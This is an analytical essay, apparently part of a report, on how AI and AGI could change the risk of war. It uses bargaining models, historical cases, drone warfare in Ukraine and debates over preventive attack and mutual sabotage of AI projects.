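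Slow communication helped to keep the peace between Britain and the United States in 1861. That November, an American warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. No transatlantic cable was working, so the news took weeks to reach London and the British reply took weeks to return. Both governments had time to calm down, and the United States released the men.

But slow news could also do harm. In June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions at the centre of the dispute. A telegraph might have prevented the war, though the Americans kept fighting over other grievances after they heard the news.

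July 1914 is less convincing as evidence that faster communication raises the risk of war once earlier crises are counted. Diplomats also had the telegraph during the crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and Bosnia in 1908, and none of these led to a general war. The wider record supports a weaker claim, that faster communication lowers the risk when the problem is missing information and raises it when leaders need time to back down. A scenario in which AI speeds up diplomacy could therefore apply a multiplier above or below 1 to the probability of war.

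### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make it nearly impossible to defend a city, yet Jervis argued that they can have the same effect as a defensive advantage. If both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can gain by attacking first, and each can protect its own forces without threatening the other's. Deterring a direct attack also cost the United States less than 1% of its national income in the 1970s. The effect depends on how states deploy the weapons. In the 1950s both sides relied on vulnerable bombers, and Jervis thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how much they could gain by striking first. AI that could find hidden submarines would weaken his argument because it would make second-strike forces vulnerable.

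At the nineteenth-century rate of 0.04 great-power wars a year, the chance of none in the 72 years since the Korean War is 0.96⁷², or about 5%. This is some evidence that the rate fell, but it is weaker than it looks because people began counting the peaceful years only after noticing the peace. Fearon also found that the decline started long before 1945. The strongest states fought each other about 18 times a century before 1800 and about five times a century afterwards. Trade, American alliances and memories of the Second World War are other possible explanations for the peace since the Korean War.

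A long peace can also occur when the risk of war is high. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites falsely detected American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Suppose, for illustration, that there were ten such incidents and each had a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of avoiding nuclear war in all ten would be 82%, so peace would be likely despite a serious risk. The political scientist Scott Sagan took near misses as evidence that the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons are less reliable than they seem. Kenneth Waltz, his opponent in a long debate, thought that fear of retaliation makes leaders careful enough to avoid nuclear war.

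Nuclear-armed states still fought smaller wars. China and the Soviet Union fought along their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Around a thousand soldiers died at Kargil. In the 1960s, the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that a limited attack looks safer when both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to discourage limited attacks, because any clash between nuclear states carries some risk of a nuclear strike on the homeland. These cases show that deterrence does not prevent limited fighting, but we cannot tell from them whether there would have been less of it without the bomb.

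War deaths can rise even as wars become less frequent. Fearon's figures imply that the 20 great-power wars of 1648–1789 killed about 4.6 million of the great powers' soldiers in total, while five in the twentieth century killed about 21.5 million. The model should therefore allow a technology to make wars both rarer and deadlier.

### Who gains from an innovation

A new technology usually spreads unevenly, and this determines whether it shifts the balance of power. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz attributed the uneven spread to how much an innovation costs and how far an army has to change its training, command and way of fighting to use it well.

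If an innovation is expensive but fits existing organisations, rich states adopt it and stay ahead. Newcomers can overtake established powers when an innovation is cheap but requires a new kind of organisation, because established powers have more old practices to change. Innovations that require both a lot of money and major reorganisation, such as aircraft carriers, spread slowly and give the leaders a long advantage. Horowitz classed nuclear weapons as requiring a lot of money but less reorganisation.

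The French defeat of 1870 shows why organisation matters. France had railways too, and its rifle was better than Prussia's. But Prussia's general staff had spent years planning and rehearsing how to move troops by rail, and Stevenson reports that the German side had twice as many soldiers in the opening battles. A modeller who predicted the winner from miles of track or rifle quality would have missed the main difference.

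AI could resemble either a weapon or a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes most of the economy, as electricity did. Horowitz later compared it to electricity and the combustion engine. The comparison fits because AI has many civilian uses and because a trained model is expensive to create but cheap to copy. Cost would then limit AI's spread less than the difficulty of reorganising to use it. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories. General-purpose machinery also had social effects that weapons do not, including riots by workers whose jobs it threatened.

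Some military uses of AI look more like the nuclear case. If one state secretly built a system that could disable a rival's defences, the military balance could change within months. AGI could also be adopted faster than earlier technologies, because it could help redesign the organisations that use it. The modelled timing of the effect therefore depends largely on which analogy is chosen. The model should run one version with a gradual, widely shared change and another with a sudden change that favours a single state.

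### Using the cases in a model

Three cases are too few for a statistical estimate, and they are not a fair sample, because people remember them for the world war or long peace that followed. The telephone also changed diplomacy, but hardly anyone asks whether it caused a war, so the famous cases probably overstate how often new technology changes the risk of war.

These cases are most useful for showing whether a technology raises or lowers the risk of war under stated conditions. A technology that gives an advantage to the side that strikes first should get a multiplier above 1 for wars that begin in a crisis. One that makes retaliation certain should get a multiplier below 1 for great-power war and a separate, possibly higher multiplier for border clashes. The modeller should test values both above and below 1 for faster communication.

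Earlier technologies also give a rough idea of how long a new technology takes to have its full effect on the risk of war. Railways had been spreading for about three decades when Prussia's partial mobilisation of 1859 exposed serious weaknesses, and Prussia needed another decade to master their military use. Nuclear weapons existed for about fifteen years before the first missile submarines made retaliation much more secure. A model can include such a delay simply by raising the multiplier in a straight line from 1 to its full value. If the full value is 1.5 and the delay is 20 years, the multiplier after ten years is 1.25.

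The size of the effect is much harder to estimate, even for nuclear weapons. If they left great-power wars as frequent as in the nineteenth century, the chance of going 72 years without one would be 5%. If they halved the rate, the chance would be 23%, and if they cut it by 90%, it would be 75%. The record fits a large reduction better, but it is also quite compatible with a modest one.

The difference between Fearon's two periods gives a loose outer limit for AI's effect on the risk of war. Armies, politics and diplomacy all changed between them, and the rate of great-power war fell by a factor of about 3.5. A scenario that gives AI a multiplier above 3.5 or below about 0.3 assumes that one technology will have a larger effect than all those changes combined. AGI might, but the argument would have to rest on how AGI would affect the risk of war, since no earlier technology provides a precedent.

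## How AI changes military strength and the cost of fighting

AI can move or narrow the bargaining range by changing p, state A's chance of winning a war, or the costs a and b of fighting it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The RAND report advises the American military on how to fight, so a modeller has to work out what its findings imply for the likelihood of war.

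### Quantity against quality

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very capable and expensive aircraft. AI makes it more attractive to buy large numbers of cheaper, less capable ones, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the RAND report, gives an estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie.

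The RAND team compares cheap aircraft with good ones using the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era. It assumes that every aircraft can aim at every enemy aircraft, so each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the enemy's numbers times the enemy's quality. A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so a force's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers.

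Suppose 300 aircraft of quality 9 meet 950 of quality 1. The first force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the second 1 × 950² = 902,500, so the second wins. The difference of 92,500 is its remaining strength, equivalent to about 304 aircraft (the square root of 92,500), so it loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300. The second force would need more than 900 aircraft to win.

The quality figure of 9 comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the American P-51D. The RAND team thinks this is about as large an advantage as a state can get over a sophisticated rival. If the 4.7-fold price gap applied to the two forces in the example, the winning force of 950 aircraft would cost as much as 202 of the better ones, a third less than the losing force.

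This result depends heavily on assuming that everyone can shoot at everyone. If the battle is a series of duels, strength is quality times numbers, and the 300 win by 2,700 to 950. The side with the cheaper aircraft would then need more than 2,700 of them, which would cost almost twice as much as the 300. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* also distinguishes aimed fire from unaimed fire, to which the square law does not apply.

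The larger force also has to arrive all at once to win. If the 950 come in two waves of 475, each wave has a strength of only 225,625, and the better aircraft defeat both waves with about 200 left. The law leaves out reinforcements and retreat, even though a commander with 300 excellent aircraft would presumably try to avoid fighting all 950 at once.

Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, examined several historical air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow the square law and works differently for attackers and defenders. In the RAND example, the 950 win only if strength rises with numbers to a power above about 1.9, so an exponent only slightly below the square law's 2 would reverse the result. A modeller can safely assume that AI makes it cheaper to field large numbers, but how much those numbers raise p is uncertain.

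If numbers do matter more, p will depend more on manufacturing capacity. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College, warns that if rivals field autonomous systems faster and produce more of them, the United States could start future wars with an advantage that erodes as the fighting goes on.

### Hiding against finding

AI can search satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts. Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) reports that the American Maven Smart System helped generate over 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026), GIS Arta, a Ukrainian system for directing artillery, cut the time from spotting a target to firing at it from about 20 minutes to under one. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) contrasts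 the growing use of AI for deception with some analysts' expectation that armies will soon have nowhere to hide.

The RAND team expects hiding to remain possible. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. They could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and reveal some real forces to add confusion. The other side would then have to combine many ambiguous signals into one picture. If each of 20 objects could be real or fake, there are about a million possible combinations, and about a trillion with 40 objects.

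Computer scientists class this problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. But an attacker with enough cheap missiles may not need a perfect solution, because it can fire at every object that might be real. The mathematics shows that an army can make finding everything very hard, but not how well it can hide in practice. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that China's army trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to enemy systems.

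Either outcome could make war more likely. If forces become easier to find, the side that strikes first gains a larger advantage, because it can destroy more before the other side responds. If forces become easier to hide, rivals have more trouble judging each other's strength, so their estimates of p can differ more.

### Command and cyberattack

AI could in principle let one headquarters direct every unit, or let every unit act alone. The RAND team expects armies to keep the existing compromise, known as mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. A lack of information limits central control more than a lack of reasoning ability does, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not.

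Central control also depends on communications. In November 2026, new restrictions on the Starshield satellite service disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed. An army whose units can operate without a connection would lose less from such a disruption, so AI may help most where commanders already delegate.

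In cyber conflict, attackers now have the advantage because they need to find only one weakness in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. The RAND team thinks AI could shift the advantage towards defence by writing software with fewer weaknesses. However, AI systems give attackers something new to break into, and an attacker who took over a network's AI security monitor would have access to everything it protects.

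James Fearon, whose bargaining model the earlier sections use, suggests that two sides might be slightly more cautious if each fears that the other has secretly broken into its systems (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Neither could then be confident that a complicated attack would work. But if only one side could disable the other's communications and protect its own, it could gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

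### Drones and autonomy in Ukraine

Recorded drone strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, which uses ACLED's data. About four in five of the strikes over that period occurred in the war between Russia and Ukraine. These figures are counts of reported events, and the number of drones is far larger. In a single year, Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

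The number of drone strikes does not reliably predict the number of deaths. Palestine had 2.6% of the strikes and 22% of the resulting deaths, while Ukraine had almost half of the strikes and 16.5% of the deaths. Palestine therefore had roughly 25 times as many deaths per strike as Ukraine. A model that converted strikes into deaths at one fixed rate would be badly wrong in both places.

The rise in strikes is also a poor measure of AI, because a drone can be deadly without making any decisions. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, reported that people remotely piloted most of the drones in Ukraine. The main types differ in who or what chooses the target:

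| Type of drone | Who or what chooses the target | When it needs a link to a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | The pilot | Throughout the flight |
| Preprogrammed | A planner, who enters coordinates before launch | Never |
| AI in the "last mile" | The pilot, after which software steers to the target | Until the pilot has chosen |
| Autonomous | Software, within an area or near a place that people set | Never |

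A remotely piloted drone is useless if the enemy jams its radio link, and pilots have become important targets. Autonomy removes both weaknesses, so both sides have a strong reason to develop it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until recently armies used machine vision widely only in the last stage of an attack, after a person had chosen the target.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes how it worked, based on accounts from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. People programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once close, it was supposed to pick its own target, probably a propane tank, based on its training. It hit a wall and exploded before it got there.

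The drones in these attacks had no antennas, and this drone's group of about six sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each and held terrain images and code for recognising targets. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia identified the model. This is good evidence that Russia is testing autonomous drones, though the account of the fatal strike comes mostly from Ukrainian officials.

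The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a drone. Similar attacks may have happened earlier. Vision of Humanity describes a May 2025 incident in which seven Russian V2U drones reportedly abandoned their planned mission and attacked a column of vehicles and civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024.

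Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance. Autonomous guidance can mean only that a drone navigates without satellites, but some Russian designs can also find and select targets. A scenario that starts in 2026 should therefore treat autonomous weapons as already in use and assume that most of their effect on p is still to come.

### Does cheaper war invite aggression?

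If an attacker loses machines instead of soldiers, starting a war does less political damage to its leaders. Machines are already taking over some dangerous work. Ukraine's ground drones completed over 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). They carried supplies and evacuated the wounded, among other tasks. Ukraine has also captured an enemy position using only unmanned systems, according to a separate summary by Vision of Humanity.

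The bargaining model shows when a lower cost of fighting would lead to war. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, B thinks A's chance is 0.45, and war would cost each of them 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing. A will accept any share above 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.55, so they can still agree. Now suppose AI cuts A's cost to 0.04. A will now accept no less than 0.56, but B will still concede only 0.55, so no peaceful split satisfies both.

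Lower costs of fighting raise the risk of war because a smaller disagreement about who would win can then prevent a settlement. They also give A a reason to challenge a status quo it used to accept, and bargaining could fail each time A makes a new demand. Lower costs do not cause war by themselves in this example. If both sides agreed that A's chance of winning was 0.6, A would demand more and B would concede it.

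Suppose the same drones also raise the defender's cost of war, from 0.1 to 0.16. B will now concede up to 0.61, and a bargain exists again, on worse terms for B. The width of the bargaining range is a + b, so a technology that does little harm to the attacker but great harm to the defender might produce more successful threats and fewer wars. A well-being model would then need to record B's loss of territory or income even though nobody had fought.

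Ukraine shows how much harm a defender can suffer even when its defences improve. Its prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered drones in November 2026 (Myronyshena, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*, 2026). In early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that his forces were shooting down 80% of such drones, and called the remaining 20% an awful situation (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones*, 2026). At that interception rate, 1,300 out of 6,500 drones would get through.

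Despite cheap drones, the war in Ukraine has so far been deadly and expensive for both sides. It killed about 95,000 people in battle in 2025, according to UCDP's figures, although no earlier war had involved so many drones. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine set aside around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026. Each drone costs only about 3,300 euros, but the low price led Ukraine to buy more of them. A model that assumes the cost of a war falls in line with the price of its weapons could therefore be wrong.

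AI could even increase the attacker's losses. Fearon guesses that it will favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them. Drones helped Ukraine stop Russian advances in this way. But they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so an attacker that adopts a technology first can still benefit.

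Mass production favours whichever state can manufacture more, whether it is attacking or defending, so a small country next to a large industrial power would become less safe. But factories are easier to see than software, so if A's advantage comes from producing a million drones a month, B can probably estimate it and make concessions. If the advantage comes from secret code, B may not believe in it until the war has started. Two scenarios with the same rise in p could therefore carry quite different risks of war.

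### Nuclear retaliation

Conventional strength matters much less between states that can destroy each other's cities. Fearon cites North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy compared with its main rivals, but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. AI could remove this protection only if it let an attacker destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop almost all of them afterwards, and Fearon doesn't expect it to do either.

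To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. For illustration, suppose a state has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, so it would have little reason to trust an AI system's estimate of 99%.

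Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) by Edward Geist, who also co-wrote the RAND report. Geist argues that combining all the sensor data for such a strike may be beyond any computer, and that the defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. As with conventional forces, this is a stronger argument against the strike being certain to succeed than against it having a good chance of success.

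Missile defence has similar limits. A defender would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and arrive among decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop an attacker from smuggling bombs into the country or sending them by underwater drone. Fearon thinks a state could also protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by separating them more strictly from other networks.

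However, AI could make retaliation much weaker without eliminating it. If the attacker's chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers rises from 90% to 99%, the number expected to survive falls from ten to one. Fearon accepts that this could reduce the damage an attacker should expect. He doubts that many leaders would risk such an attack in peacetime, but sees more danger in a crisis, when each side might fear that the other is about to strike.

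Mobile launchers already look more vulnerable than they once did. Iran's missile salvos fell by 86% within two weeks during the American and Israeli campaign of 2026. An analysis by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cited by Vision of Humanity, attributes the fall to constant surveillance and machine vision that found Iran's mobile launchers. But a nuclear first strike has to succeed within minutes or hours, not two weeks, and the missiles Iran could still fire would have been catastrophic if they had carried nuclear warheads.

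Some fear that AI and better sensors could create "transparent oceans", where submarines could be tracked continuously. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them. This would not help Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines but has no lake of that size.

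Countermeasures also take time. A state might improve its detection software in months, while its rival could need years to build new submarines or launchers. Meanwhile, the rival might put its forces on higher alert or build more warheads, and Fearon warns that these responses create new dangers. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack, including one on a rival's AI programme, even if a disarming strike were impossible. A scenario model can represent this by raising the hazard of nuclear war during crises, then gradually lowering it as the threatened state rebuilds its ability to retaliate.

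## When a coming shift in power makes attack tempting

A state that is growing stronger can provoke a preventive war without threatening anyone, because its rival may prefer a war now to a worse bargain later. German generals favoured such a war before 1914, partly because of Russia's planned railways. AGI could create a similar fear of falling behind much more quickly, so modellers need to know how large and sudden a shift in power must be to lead to war.

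### When a declining state attacks

Preventive war comes from a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot bind itself to treat its rival well once it is stronger. Fearon modelled this in 1995, and Powell later generalised the result.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 every year forever, such as the income from a disputed region. Each state values 1 next year at δ today, where the discount factor δ is less than 1. The whole stream is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9. If the declining state fights this year, it can expect to win a share d1 of the stream and lose C in the fighting. If it fights next year, it can expect only a smaller share, d2.

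To prevent war, the rising state has to make peace worth at least as much to its rival as fighting now. It can hand over all of this year's benefits, worth 1. From next year on, however, it will concede only what the weakened rival could then get by fighting, which is d2/(1 − δ) − C, or nothing if that is negative. The declining state therefore attacks if:

d1/(1 − δ) − C > 1 + δ × max(0, d2/(1 − δ) − C)

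Suppose δ is 0.9 and the declining state's share falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Attacking is worth 5 − C, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 2 − C). If C is 3, attacking is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1, so the state attacks. If its rival also loses 3, the war destroys 6 of the 10 they were fighting over. A permanent equal split would have given each of them 5, but the rising state could not commit to one. With this δ and these shares, the declining state attacks whenever C is below 4.

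A fall from 0.5 to 0.45 never causes war. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − C), or 5.05 − 0.9C, which is more than 5 − C at any cost. (If C is above 4.5, waiting is worth 1 and attacking less than 0.5.)

The threshold of 4 assumes that the rising state makes the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. If war costs each side C, the rising state will accept no less than 8 − C from next year on, which leaves 2 + C for its rival. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (2 + C) to the declining state, so it attacks only if C is below about 1.2. Real bargaining probably lies between the two versions, so a modeller should try both.

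### Why speed matters

If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.2 takes six years, at 0.05 a year, the declining state never attacks, whatever the war would cost. The rising state can keep the peace by giving its rival a share of the benefits each year. With C = 1, that share is 85% in the first year, 60% in the sixth and 10% in every year after that. If the whole fall comes in one year, the rising state would have to provide all the compensation at once, which is impossible because it exceeds 100% of a year's benefits.

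Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. It also covers bargaining over sources of power, such as high ground or, in the case of AI, advanced chips. A state that gives these up will be weaker in the next round. Fearon found that this does not lead to war as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. For war to result, a single concession must shift power sharply, and Powell calculates how sharply when war destroys part of what the states are fighting over. If war destroys 20% of it, the concession has to change the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Selling a rival a few more chips would hardly do that, unless those chips were the last thing it needed to build a decisive weapon.

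Powell describes another route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If keeping up in an AI race cost 0.2 a year in the example, the total cost would be 2, and an attack that ended the race for less could look like a saving.

### Why nuclear weapons restrain

Nuclear weapons raise C. Suppose a conventional war would cost 1 and a nuclear exchange 30, three times the value of the whole stake. A 10% risk that the war turns nuclear then raises the expected cost to about 4, enough to prevent the attack in the example.

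Nuclear weapons also limit how far d2 can fall. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that has fallen behind in AI can still bid, and it may care more about surviving than its rival cares about conquering it. This holds as long as its nuclear forces can survive a first strike, which Fearon expects they can.

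This protection is weaker against sabotage. A cyberattack on a data centre risks far less than an invasion, so its C is much lower. The attacker is also trying to stop the fall from d1 to d2, not to win the stake. A scenario model should therefore treat sabotage as a separate event with its own probability of escalating into war. With invented figures, a 5% yearly hazard of serious sabotage and a 2% chance that it escalates would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard of war.

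### AGI as the coming shift

AGI leads to preventive war in this model only if it causes a large and sudden shift in power. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and stresses that it may be impossible. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that anyone who wants the United States to race for such an advantage has to assume that it is possible and that states put survival first. On those assumptions, China would have strong reason to stop the United States from winning, so the argument for racing also gives reason to expect a great-power conflict.

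Leaders cannot know in advance how far their share will fall. Suppose they see a probability π that a rival's AI project will cut their share from 0.5 to 0.2 next year, and otherwise expect no change. With C = 1, attacking is worth 4 and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (π × 1 + (1 − π) × 4), so they attack if π is above 22%. With C = 3, they attack only if π is above 44%. Both thresholds are below 50%, so a state can start a preventive war over a shift that it thinks will probably not happen.

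*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) presents a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applies it to three AGI scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which need not become wars.

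In the bargaining model, one reason for this difference is that a state with a monopoly on AGI is also a declining state if it expects others to catch up. Suppose its share would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, the same drop of 0.3 as before. Attacking is worth 8 − C, and the rival can still hand over at most 1 this year, so the monopolist attacks whenever C is below 7.

| Fall in the declining state's share | It attacks if C is below (rising state makes the offers) | It attacks if C is below (declining state makes the offers) |
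|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.45 in one year | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 0.5 to 0.2 over six years | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 0.5 to 0.2 in one year | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 in one year | 7 | 1.3 |

The gap almost disappears when the declining state makes the offers, so this is not a strong argument on its own. But a monopolist might also have weapons that lower C. It would also know that AGI works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a guess about its rival's project. However, a monopolist has peaceful ways to stay ahead, such as refusing to sell chips.

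### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might sabotage each other's AI projects without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on this possibility. The theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. As Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether the rival loses control of it or uses it against them. On their account, states will therefore disable any project that gets too close to superintelligence, by anything from covertly spoiling training runs to physically damaging data centres. Because every state expects this, none dares to race for a monopoly. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent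 AI*, the three predict that MAIM will become the default.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the theory into three claims and puts a probability on each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
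- If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

The product is about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will work as a brake on AI. For a conflict model, other combinations matter more. The first two claims together give a 42% chance of serious sabotage. Multiplying this by the 40% chance that the United States does not back down gives 17%. That 17% includes outcomes short of war, because the United States might move its work to hardened underground data centres. The estimates also have no time limit, so a modeller has to choose a period before converting them into a hazard rate.

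Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, and Mazarr restates their objections in a later essay. They doubt the threat is credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that the computers for advanced AI are still concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to sabotage. Both can be right, because delaying a project requires far less damage than destroying an industry.

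The timing of an attack is a harder problem for MAIM. AI improves in many small steps, so there is no obvious moment to strike, and intelligence on a rival's progress may be too poor to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that watching a rival's progress, which MAIM depends on, is harder than its proponents admit. A state that reached superintelligence unnoticed might then be able to block any attack. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could also start with small cyberattacks to show the United States where China's limits are.

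Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which neither side gains by striking first. Under MAIM, each side must be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence, and the RAND team feared this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. But sabotage that fails to stop AI can still start a war, so MAIM's weaknesses as a deterrent are little reason to lower an estimate of the risk of conflict. If the RAND team is right, a scenario in which both governments adopt MAIM as policy should have a higher hazard of war than one in which neither does.

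### How a state can deter sabotage

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI projects into three groups. First, a state can hide, harden or duplicate its projects. This is expensive and may slow its own research, and an attacker will look for whatever is left unprotected. Second, a state can threaten to retaliate, but this does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. A threat to retaliate in kind might also do little to deter a state that is losing the race, because that state would welcome damage to both sides' AI programmes. Third, a state can reassure its rival so that the rival has less reason to attack.

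These approaches can undermine each other. A data centre that a rival could easily destroy reassures that rival, because the owner can't use it to gain a monopoly, but it also invites attack. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, with security good enough to stop criminals but not a rival state. People who want the United States to win the race should want the reverse.

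### Is ambiguity or speed the danger?

Two other chapters in the collection disagree about what makes the race to AGI dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. This kind of uncertainty led to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. Kreps therefore thinks faster development could be safer, as long as governments can see enough of each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. AGI could then help keep the peace by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

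Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Companies racing each other already cut corners. Some used to hold back a finished model for many months, but outside testers now often get days or weeks to test a model. States had decades to work out the rules of nuclear deterrence, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a frightened government might strike on incomplete information.

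Kreps and Brundage are partly describing different causes of war. Transparency helps when states misjudge each other's strength, but it cannot solve a commitment problem and may reveal one. Powell gives the example of Britain, which went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted.

The earlier example, with C = 1 and a threshold of 22%, shows when transparency helps. Leaders who think there is a 30% chance of a large shift attack if they get no better information. If they could learn the truth in time, they would attack only when the shift was really coming, so the chance of an attack would fall to 30%. Leaders who think the chance is 15% do not attack without better information, and learning the truth raises the chance of an attack from zero to 15%. Transparency therefore makes peace more likely when leaders' initial estimate is above the threshold and less likely when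 it is below. A scenario model that always gave "more transparency" a multiplier below 1 would miss the cases where it makes an attack more likely.

### Beliefs matter more than facts

In the condition for war, d2 is the value leaders expect, whether or not they are right. Mueller's point that leaders act on what they believe, made about disarming strikes, therefore applies to AGI more broadly. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought that waiting would be worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

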